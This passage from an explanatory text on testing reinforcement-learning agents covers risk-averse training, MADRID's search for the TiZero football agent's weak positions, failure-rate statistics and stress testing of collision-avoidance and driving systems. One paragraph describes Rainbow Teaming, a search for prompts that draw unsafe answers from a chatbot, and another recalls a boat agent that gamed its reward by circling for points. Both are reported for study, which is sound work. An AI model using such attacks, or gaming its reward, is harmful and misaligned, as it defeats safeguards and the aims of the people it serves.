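Training on only the worst outcomes takes far more data than training on all of them. *Return Capping* (2025) explains that in the standard method, the agent plays a batch of games and then trains to improve its results in only the worst share α, discarding the rest. According to *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this makes learning less efficient by a factor of 1/α. For the worst 5%, the factor is 20, so a batch of 1,000 games leaves only 50 to learn from.

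The discarded games include all the best ones, so the agent can't learn from its successes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this problem "blindness to success" and proposes adding a second learning signal that uses every game. *Return Capping* also keeps all the games but limits how much credit a very good one can get.

The loss in average performance depends on the task. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured it in simulated robots that collect rewards but also incur safety costs, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The worst tenth of episodes here are those with the highest costs. A robot that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten averages 10, well within the budget, but its worst tenth averages 100.

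In one task, a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Three standard methods earned returns of about 25, with safety costs of 110 to 134 in their worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints. As they tightened these, the robot gave up the task, with returns falling towards zero, but it remained unsafe, with costs in the worst tenth of episodes staying above about 130.

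In HalfCheetah, where a simulated runner has to keep to a speed limit, caution reduced the reward only slightly. A standard method earned a reward of 3,146 with a worst-tenth cost of 581. Tetteh and Fleming's controller cut that cost to zero and earned 2,868, or 9% less, after half as much training.

They suggest that the worst cases can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and successful are common. All the runner's test episodes were within budget, compared with 7% in a navigation task where the robot had to press buttons. But every success came from a running task and every navigation task failed, so other differences between running and navigation could also explain the results.

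### Flaw or discovery?

An expert's discomfort with a tactic is not reliable evidence that the tactic is bad. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, which presses on an opposing stone from diagonally above. Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some spectators thought the program's operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

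Similarly, the poker program Libratus, which plays two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, sometimes made *overbets*, bets many times larger than the pot, which professionals associated with bad players. In January 2017 Libratus beat four top specialists over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

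Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, also made huge bets, and it lost to professionals in 2015 by about 0.092 big blinds per hand. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, Ganzfried (2015) mentions bets of 20,000 chips into a pot of 500. Claudico's makers suspected a weakness and removed such bets partway through the match.

Whether an overbet is sound depends on how often it is a bluff, so the two programs could make bets of the same size while one plays well and the other badly. An opponent who calls Claudico's 20,000 wins 20,500 against a bluff and loses 20,000 against a better hand, so calling breaks even when 49.4% of these bets are bluffs (20,000/40,500). At that rate, the opponent can't profit from calling even after working out the strategy. If 60% are bluffs, calling every time earns an average of 4,300 chips per call.

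This suggests one criterion for a discovery, which is that the tactic still works against an opponent who has prepared for it. Libratus's overbets meet it unusually well, because the professionals received a log of all its hands at the end of each day and still lost. One tactic passing the test doesn't make the whole policy safe, since a prepared opponent may find a weakness elsewhere in it. Nobody has tested the German navy this way. The tournament kept players anonymous, so nobody could track how Diplodocus played from game to game, and a French player who knew the opening might invade Germany. But the criterion is too strict for a game with seven players, where the others can combine to ruin even an excellent position, so a tactic that works against the opponents it meets still has some value.

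Another criterion is that the tactic survives a change of simulator. A dogfighting agent whose attack works only because the simulation has no debris would fail this test. The test matters less in Go or poker, where the program plays the real game and simulator errors can't inflate its results. In Diplomacy, the agent trains against simulated people, so the tournament against real people was a change of simulator, and Diplodocus passed on average. The conditions also changed by accident when a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. This could hurt an England that had abandoned its home and needed time to win it back, but Bakhtin and colleagues don't report those games separately.

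Neither criterion would rule out the boat that circled a lagoon for points. It didn't need an opponent's cooperation, and it might have circled just as well in a more realistic simulation of water. It fails a third criterion, that a tactic must serve the true objective, which was to finish the race. This criterion is the decisive one, though it requires people to say what they want. Move 37 and the overbets meet it, because the move helped to win a game of Go and the overbets won chips, which was all that people wanted from those programs.

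A player who wants the highest average score over many games should probably learn Diplodocus's German opening, but one who needs a decent result in every round should not. The reviewer who called Diplodocus-Low exceptional likewise judged its risks generally correct in single games but added that in tournaments "it goes for broke a bit too much".

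## A football team whose mistakes appear only in chosen positions

The experts who reviewed Diplodocus could judge it only on the positions that came up in the games they watched. In a simulator, testers can choose the positions themselves. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, did this for football (soccer) with a search method called MADRID. They tested TiZero, the leading agent for Google Research Football, a simulator where two teams of eleven play under ordinary rules, including offside.

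### How TiZero learned to play

In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained one neural network to control all ten outfield players, each acting on its own observations. Simple hand-written rules control the goalkeeper. Each outfield player receives 268 numbers describing the positions of the ball and the other players, who is tired, who is offside, the score and the time left. It then chooses among 19 actions, such as passing, shooting and sprinting. A match lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes.

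An untrained team rarely scores, so training started with ten levels of increasing difficulty. The first level put the team and the ball close to a weak opponent's goal. Later levels moved them farther away and made the opponents faster.

After that, the team improved by self-play. It played 80% of its games against its latest saved version and the rest against older ones. Once it was winning 80% of the time, it faced the whole collection of saved versions, with more games against those it beat less often. An opponent that TiZero beat with probability p had a weight of (1 − p)², so one it beat 60% of the time appeared 64 times as often as one it beat 95% of the time. Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics chips.

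| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | +1 |
| Conceding a goal | −1 |
| Making a successful pass before a goal | +0.05 |
| Having the ball | +0.0001 per step |
| Crowding together | −0.001 |
| Leaving the playing area | −0.001 |

All teammates receive the same reward, and the other team receives its negative. The shaping rewards are small compared with the reward for a goal. A team that kept the ball for an entire match would earn only 0.3 for possession.

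TiZero's results were excellent by ordinary measures. It won 85% of its matches against other systems, drew 8.5% and lost 6.5%, while the next best system won 54.3%. Its TrueSkill rating, which is calculated from match results, was 45.2, against 37.2 for that system. It averaged 19.2 passes per match, and no other system averaged more than 11.5. Lin and colleagues show it setting an offside trap, in which the defenders move up the pitch together to leave an attacker offside. *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration* (2025) still called TiZero state of the art two years later, and tried to make it learn faster by adding rewards for exploration.

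### How the search works

A position in MADRID is a list of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play continues from there for 128 steps, about 13 seconds, or until someone scores. A team's result is 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 otherwise.

The search can't simply look for positions where TiZero concedes, because in some of them any team would concede. It looks for high regret instead. Nobody has the best possible football policy to compare TiZero with, so Samvelyan and colleagues substitute a *reference policy*, another agent that need not be especially good. If V(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B from a given position, T is TiZero and R is the reference policy, the estimate is

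$$\text{regret} \approx V(R, T) - V(T, T)$$

Both terms describe the same side of the same position against TiZero, and they differ only in which policy plays that side. No reference policy can do better on average than the best possible policy, so the formula gives a lower bound on the true regret, apart from chance variation in the games.

MADRID keeps an *archive* of positions because a search for the single worst one might return many versions of the same mistake. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts positions by which cell the ball is in. It has a separate set of cells for each of 51 reference policies, which are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the simulator's three built-in bots. This gives 8,160 slots, each holding the position with the highest regret found so far.

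The search fills some slots with random positions and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored position and its reference policy.
2. Shift the ball and players by small random amounts.
3. Estimate the regret by playing the new position four times with the reference policy and four times with TiZero in its place.
4. Find the slot that matches the new ball location, and store the position there if the slot is empty or its current occupant has lower regret.

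Here is one round with invented numbers. The search picks a position with a regret of 0.25, in which the ball is near the opponent's goal at (0.62, 0.10). It moves the ball to (0.70, 0.04), which lies in a neighbouring cell, and shifts all 20 players slightly. The games then go as follows:

| Who plays the attacking side | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
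| TiZero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The estimated regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the neighbouring cell holds a position with a regret of 0.3, the new position replaces it. The original position stays in its own cell, and a later round can start from either the original or the new position.

### Random positions made TiZero look strong

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first tried random positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero generally did better than the reference policies. Testing only random positions would therefore have supported TiZero's place in the league table.

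The second search kept an archive but filled it only with fresh random positions. It matched MADRID at first and then fell behind. Bad positions evidently tend to be close to other bad positions, so altering a known one is more productive than picking a new one at random.

After 5,000 rounds, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the positions MADRID had found. The reference policies scored about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining games had no goals. Regret was usually higher when the ball was near the goal the reference policy was attacking. In one position, regret reached 1.75 of a possible 2, meaning the reference policy scored nearly every time and TiZero, playing the same side, nearly always conceded.

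The search selected these positions for being bad, so the 90% is not a failure rate. Luck may also have inflated it somewhat. If both policies score half the time from some position and never concede, playing four games with each will still give an estimated regret of 0.5 or more about 14% of the time. A search that tries ten such positions has a 79% chance of finding at least one that looks this bad. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report replaying the stored positions to check for this. Luck is unlikely to explain MADRID's advantage, however, because the second search also kept its highest estimates and did worse.

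### Reward, practice or information?

The researchers watched videos of the worst positions and described 11 weaknesses. They did not retrain TiZero with a different reward or different starting positions, so the causes are unconfirmed, but the published details of its training make some explanations more likely than others.

**Offside passes.** TiZero frequently passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. From the same position, the reference policy kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules, although its input marks offside players. The 0.05 reward for a pass is an unlikely cause, because even if an offside pass earned it, wasting a good attack would lose far more reward. The most likely cause is that TiZero rarely met such positions in training. MADRID can start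 several attackers behind the defence, whereas a team that times its runs well would seldom have them there when a pass is due. This would also explain how the same agent can set an offside trap in an ordinary match.

**Own goals.** In some positions TiZero's players shot into their own net without being forced to. The reward deducts a full point for an own goal, and the reference policies often counterattacked and scored from the same positions. Neither the reward nor the rules input plausibly explains these shots, so the remaining explanation is again a lack of practice in such positions.

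TiZero often shot from a narrow angle when it could have moved towards the centre first. Its discount factor was 0.999 per step, so spending 20 steps on a better angle reduces the value of a goal by only 2%. If the move raises the chance of scoring from 20% to 30%, moving clearly gives a higher expected reward. In a crowded match, though, a defender might arrive first, so shooting early could be a sensible habit that fails when the attacker has an unusually large amount of space.

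In other positions, TiZero waited too long and lost the ball. The reward for possession is too small to explain this. Delaying a chance worth V points by one step loses 0.001V through discounting and gains 0.0001 for keeping the ball, so waiting increases the total reward only if V is below 0.1. A clear chance in front of goal is worth much more than that.

TiZero sometimes shot when a teammate was better placed, while all three built-in bots regularly passed. Too large a reward for passing would make it pass when it should shoot. TiZero's high average number of passes didn't reveal this weakness because it doesn't measure whether the passes came at the right moments.

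**Constant sprinting.** TiZero's players sprinted all the time, even when shooting, and often missed easy chances as a result. The reference policies slowed down before shooting and scored more often. TiZero's reward doesn't penalize sprinting separately, but it doesn't need to if sprinting leads to fewer goals. The early training levels may have encouraged the habit, since running straight at a weak team's goal would usually have worked.

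Sprinting also hurt the defence. In one example, an opponent walked the ball past three defenders, who tried to block instead of tackling, and scored. Self-play is a plausible cause, because a team that always sprints gives its copies no practice against slow dribblers. TiZero also played older versions of itself, some of which may have run more slowly, but the (1 − p)² rule rarely selected opponents it already beat. Lockheed's dogfighting team had guarded against this by giving every training opponent a minimum share of the fights.

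There is also a more general reason to doubt that the reward or the input caused these errors. Most of the reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero, so they presumably learned from the same reward and input. If they avoided the errors, neither the reward nor the input can have made the errors inevitable. TiZero may have lost some skills during training, as Gran Turismo Sophy did between stages. The argument is weaker for individual mistakes, because the paper usually doesn't identify which reference policy avoided which mistake, and the built-in bots work differently from TiZero.

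### Training on the failures

Retraining TiZero on the positions in the archive, with the reward unchanged, would be a direct test. If the mistakes disappeared, the likely cause would be that the original training had not covered those positions well enough. Samvelyan and colleagues propose such training as future work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan's doctoral thesis (2024, online December 2025), repeats the football study without the retraining.

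The thesis does take that step for a language model, using a related method called Rainbow Teaming. Its archive stores prompts that lead a chatbot to give unsafe answers, with 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack. A second language model rewrites stored prompts to suit other cells, and a third judges whether the new prompt produces a less safe answer than the old one.

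Samvelyan built 15 such archives for a small version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the other three, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the search was run again on the retrained model, it found new prompts that succeeded 39% of the time. Testing only the old prompts would have made the repair look nearly complete. The same could happen in football, so anyone who retrained TiZero on MADRID's positions would need to repeat the search afterwards.

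### What MADRID can miss

MADRID finds a mistake only if one of its reference policies avoids it. If TiZero and all 51 reference policies overlook the same pass, the estimated regret is zero. This is a risk because 48 of those policies come from TiZero's own training and may make the same mistakes.

The test misses some other faults because the defending side is always TiZero. If TiZero defends so poorly that both the reference policy and TiZero score against it, the regret is 1 − 1 = 0. The test found the weakness against slow runners partly because TiZero never attacks that way itself.

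Each test also covers only the first 13 seconds of a match, which is too short to show whether constant sprinting exhausts the players or how TiZero protects a lead or plays from behind. Because the archive sorts positions only by the location of the ball, it can keep only one of two different mistakes in the same part of the pitch under each reference policy. The thesis acknowledges that fixed categories also limit the prompt archives, and suggests letting the search discover new categories or store several examples in each cell.

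The archive also doesn't show how often these positions arise in real matches. MADRID fills a slot whether or not a match would ever reach the position in it, and TiZero lost only 6.5% of its matches despite the 11 weaknesses. An opponent who could steer play towards these positions might do much better. But MADRID places the players directly, so its results don't show that any team could reach these positions through play.

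## Estimating how often an agent fails

MADRID's archive shows positions where TiZero plays badly, but not how often it would play badly in real matches. The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the agent many times in randomly chosen situations of the kind it will face and count the failures. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, testers may see none and then have to decide how strongly that result suggests the agent is reliable.

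### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, and each episode is independent of the others. The chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record this long would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

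The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%.

Some of the good results in earlier sections look weaker under this rule. Lockheed's dogfighting agent never lost by hitting the hard deck in 300 test fights, but that record is consistent with losing that way in 1% of fights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that their driving policy caused none of its collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, but it could still cause collisions in almost 0.3% of scenarios.

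The bound applies only to the agent and the mix of situations in the test. Strictly speaking, a new version of the agent has to be tested from scratch. The bound also no longer holds if an opponent can steer the agent into situations it handles badly, because that changes the mix.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. The table lists this goal and two harder ones, with the time each would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

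| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

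The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the chance variation in a count of deaths. A count of x rare events typically varies by about √x, so its relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. For an error of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Even the smallest figure for deaths, 275 million miles, is optimistic. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of having none and passing the test. A fleet ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time.

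Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company would have to put all those cars on the road before knowing whether they are safe. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods as well as test driving, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever methods they use.

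### Learning from weaker agents

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but random testing can be too slow in a simulator too. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied two kinds of simulated agent at DeepMind. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body with 21 joint movements. It had to stay standing from a random starting pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Both agents' rewards included a large penalty for failing.

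The humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on. From a shorter test, they would probably have concluded that it never fell.

Uesato and colleagues wanted to test the agent mainly from dangerous starting conditions. A neural network could learn to recognise these from examples of failure, but the finished agent fails too rarely to supply the examples. Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, so the researchers used existing training records. Each record contained the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether it failed. They trained a predictor on these records to estimate the probability of failure from any starting condition.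 They used only the last 150,000 of the driver's roughly 270,000 training episodes and the last 200,000 of the humanoid's roughly 275,000, which left out the early period when the agents failed very often.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents have trouble with similar situations. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where g(x) is the difficulty of start x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. If a sharp bend is 50 times as dangerous as a gentle one for a beginner, it is also 50 times as dangerous for the finished driver, though both risks are far smaller. The predictor can then rank the starts correctly even if it misjudges how good the finished driver is.

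To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. Scoring a track or pose with the predictor takes almost no computation compared with running an episode.

| Episodes needed | Driver, random testing | Driver, with predictor | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, with predictor |
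|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in episodes because the predictor needs training. For the humanoid, a random search took 77 hours on average, while the new method took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. Including training, the new method was about 61 times faster.

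### Correcting the estimate

A test that concentrates on dangerous starts will produce far too many failures. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that the test chose unusually often. Let P(x) be the probability of start x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test. If c_t is 1 when the agent fails in episode t and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

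$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Suppose, for example, that 1% of starts are awkward and the agent fails from 10% of them, while it never fails from an ordinary start. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes and makes half of them awkward would expect these results:

| Start | Share in normal use | Share in test | Weight | Episodes | Failures | Weighted failures |
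|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 50 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent failed in 5% of the test episodes, but the weighted total is 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 random episodes, the tester would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. The tester would need about 50,000 random episodes to see 50 failures.

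The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but a good Q makes it more precise. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best Q is proportional to P(x) times the square root of the probability that x ends in failure. If two starts are equally common in normal use but one is 100 times as likely to end in failure, Q should therefore pick that one ten times as often.

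The results show a much larger saving for finding one failure than for estimating the failure rate. A search can stop after the first fall, while a reliable estimate has to include all the common ways of falling. The researchers checked their estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

### Choosing among fifty agents

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the test gave no basis for choosing among them. If the episodes were split equally, each of the 36 had completed 10,000 without a fall. By the 3/n rule, such a version could still fall as often as about once every 3,300 episodes.

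Testing with the predictor quickly identified the weaker versions of the agent. The version it selected was, on average, more than three times as reliable as one picked at random from those still tied for first place.

A tester also couldn't simply have taken the last version, because reliability rose and fell during training and the final version wasn't especially safe. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the agent saw too few failures in training to learn steadily from them. Agent A in the first section had the same problem, since fixing its one weakness gained it little average reward.

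### The likeliest path to a near collision

The predictor chooses only how an episode starts. In *adaptive stress testing*, an adversary also influences what happens afterwards. It uses reinforcement learning to find ways to make a system fail, and it receives more reward for a likely failure than for an unlikely one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. American regulators were developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

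In the simulator, the pilots fly according to a statistical model learned from radar data on American air traffic. They follow every instruction exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The adversary picks the random seeds that determine the pilots' other manoeuvres. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the adversary therefore doesn't have to control every part of a complicated simulator directly. Choosing seeds also lets testers treat ACAS X as a black box, because replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter.

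The adversary's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a fixed bonus, d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and p measures how likely the pilots' latest manoeuvres are under the traffic model. The distance term rewards the adversary for bringing the aircraft closer together, even before it has caused a near collision. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's likelihood. If a path's three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, its total probability is 0.1 and its logarithms sum to −2.3. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the total is 0.008 and the sum is −4.8, so the first path gives the adversary a higher reward.

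This reward can itself be misweighted. Suppose that R_E is zero and the most likely near collision has a log-likelihood of −40, for a total reward of −40. Suppose also that an uneventful flight has a log-likelihood of −20, with the aircraft 3,000 feet apart. With distance in feet, the uneventful flight earns −3,020, so the adversary seeks the near collision. With distance in nautical miles, the same flight earns about −20.5, which is more than the near collision earns, so the adversary no longer seeks one. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough to prevent this.

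A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft found a near collision in 18, and a search of 100 encounters among three aircraft found one in 25. These are not failure rates, because the result for each encounter is the worst of 1,000 or 2,000 simulated futures, and the aircraft started on courses likely to bring them close. In a separate random test of nearly 6 million encounters, a later prototype allowed a near collision in 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS.

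Several near collisions between two aircraft began when the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed an instruction to climb and flew towards it. With three aircraft, the search found a fault in how the systems coordinate. They coordinate in pairs to set which aircraft should climb and which should descend, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were then told to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this fault, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems.

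Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that ACAS X handled badly and TCAS handled well. They ran both systems with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for a near collision under ACAS X and a safe distance under TCAS. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 such encounters. When they swapped the systems' roles, they found 39. The later ACAS X prototype was therefore safer overall but worse in some encounters, partly because it gave its warnings later.

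### Surrounding cars that test the driver

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined a learned adversary with importance sampling to estimate crash rates. In the simulated traffic, the surrounding cars nearly always behave like human drivers in recorded data. At selected moments, the most dangerous of these cars makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

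Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in ordinary traffic affects whether a crash occurs. Feng and colleagues discard every moment when a crash is not possible in the near future and connect the remaining ones, so that the reward at the end of an episode applies only to the decisions that mattered. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An otherwise identical network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

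Each crash lowers the network's reward, and lowers it more if the crash would carry a large weight in the final estimate. The network therefore learns to make the estimate precise, which requires it to produce all the common kinds of crash often enough. The training data also mattered. When the researchers trained the network on traffic it was controlling itself, the crash rate in the test rose steadily, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate of the car's crash rate came out too low. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate policy that stayed the same throughout training.

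On a two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary 400-metre drives. In the hostile traffic it crashed about once in 311, so an average crash there counted as roughly 1/20,000 of an ordinary one. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and 91,000 with the new method. (190 million ordinary tests produce about 30 crashes, which is the number the square-root rule requires for a 30% error at 90% confidence.) The weighted results also matched ordinary traffic for different types of crash and for the difference in speed at impact.

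Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated cars around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million. These reductions are the largest in the paper but also the hardest to verify. In simulation, the researchers could compare their estimate with more than 200 million ordinary tests, but nobody can drive a real car around a track that often. The estimate also covers only the dangers in the model, which are other vehicles and the shape of the road, and leaves out others such as weather.

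### Failures that are unrealistic, and failures that stay hidden

An adversary can make almost any system fail by doing something absurd. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to fly hard against an instruction before obeying it, or to swerve up or down suddenly just as another aircraft was about to pass. The likelihood term in the reward discourages such paths, but its accuracy depends on the traffic model. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby aircraft well before it gives instructions. The simulator didn't include the effect of those warnings, so Lee and colleagues think sudden swerves are even rarer than their model predicts.

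Testers can also restrict where episodes start. MADRID places its players anywhere, but Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from another trained agent's movements, at moments when that agent was upright and did not later fall. A body could therefore reach and recover from every starting pose.

A search can miss a whole class of failures, and this objection is harder to answer. The adversary found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was possible in those cases. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because a directed search doesn't sample simulated futures at random. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system cannot fail, would settle the question, but it is seldom practical for large systems.

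A missed class can also distort an importance-sampling estimate. Suppose the agent in the worked example also fails from 0.1% of ordinary starts, which raises its true failure rate to about 0.2%. There is a 61% chance that none of the test's 500 ordinary episodes fails, in which case the estimate is about 0.1%, half the true rate. If one does fail, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.3%. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but most single tests underestimate the failure rate.

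Uesato and colleagues reply that their predictor learned from weaker agents, so it tends to overestimate danger, and that the humanoid version assigns a higher risk to starts unlike any in its training data. They add that testers can run random episodes alongside the directed ones and use the random estimate if those episodes turn up several failures. At worst, this takes twice as long as random testing alone. A random test of the same length would also usually miss a failure too rare for the directed test to catch. None of this helps if the finished agent fails very rarely and in a completely new way.

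### Tests that agents have already learned

Known failures can be used to test the next version of an agent, but they become less informative once the agent has practised on them. Uesato and colleagues reran the humanoid from every start that had made it fall during training. For most of the agents, this found a failure sooner than random testing did, but one agent passed every old start and still fell from new ones. Samvelyan's retrained chatbot likewise resisted nearly all the old attacks, but many attacks from a new search still worked.

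Training on hard cases is still worthwhile. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, which cut its failure rate about 20-fold. But testers then need new starting conditions to measure the improvement.

### Deciding what to repair

Fixing rare failures can make ordinary performance worse. If ACAS X gave its instructions earlier, it would prevent some of the near collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres, but it would also give pilots more unnecessary alerts. The later prototype issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. Agents trained on conditional value at risk, which counts only the worst episodes, can also perform worse on average.

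Frequency multiplied by severity puts these costs on one scale. The table shows made-up figures for a self-driving car.

| Failure | How often | Cost each time | Expected cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes a kerb | 1 trip in 100 | $50 | $0.50 |
| Hits the car ahead in a queue | 1 in 10,000 | $8,000 | $0.80 |
| Fails to give way at a junction | 1 in 200,000 | $400,000 | $2.00 |
| Hits a car reversing on a highway | 1 in 20 million | $4 million | $0.20 |

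The junction failures rank first, although scraped kerbs are far more common and a crash with the reversing car is far more serious. Repairs have costs too. If the car could avoid the junction failures by waiting longer, and the delay cost passengers $1.50 per trip, the repair would save a net $0.50 per trip. At $2.50 per trip, the delay would cost more than the failures it prevented.

Ranking failures requires both their frequency and their severity. Adaptive stress testing searches for the likeliest near collision and treats all near collisions as equally bad, so someone has to judge their severity separately. Feng and colleagues' method comes closer to supplying both, because it estimates how often crashes happen at each difference in speed. In a contest, the ranking should use the frequency an opponent could cause, which may be far higher than the frequency in random tests.

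Failures that testers have never seen belong in the ranking too. Suppose the car has completed 100,000 random trips without hitting a pedestrian, and such a crash would cost $400,000. By the 3/n rule, the crash rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, which gives an expected cost of up to $12 per trip. That is more than three times the total expected cost of the four known failures, so further testing for pedestrian crashes could be worth more than any of the repairs.
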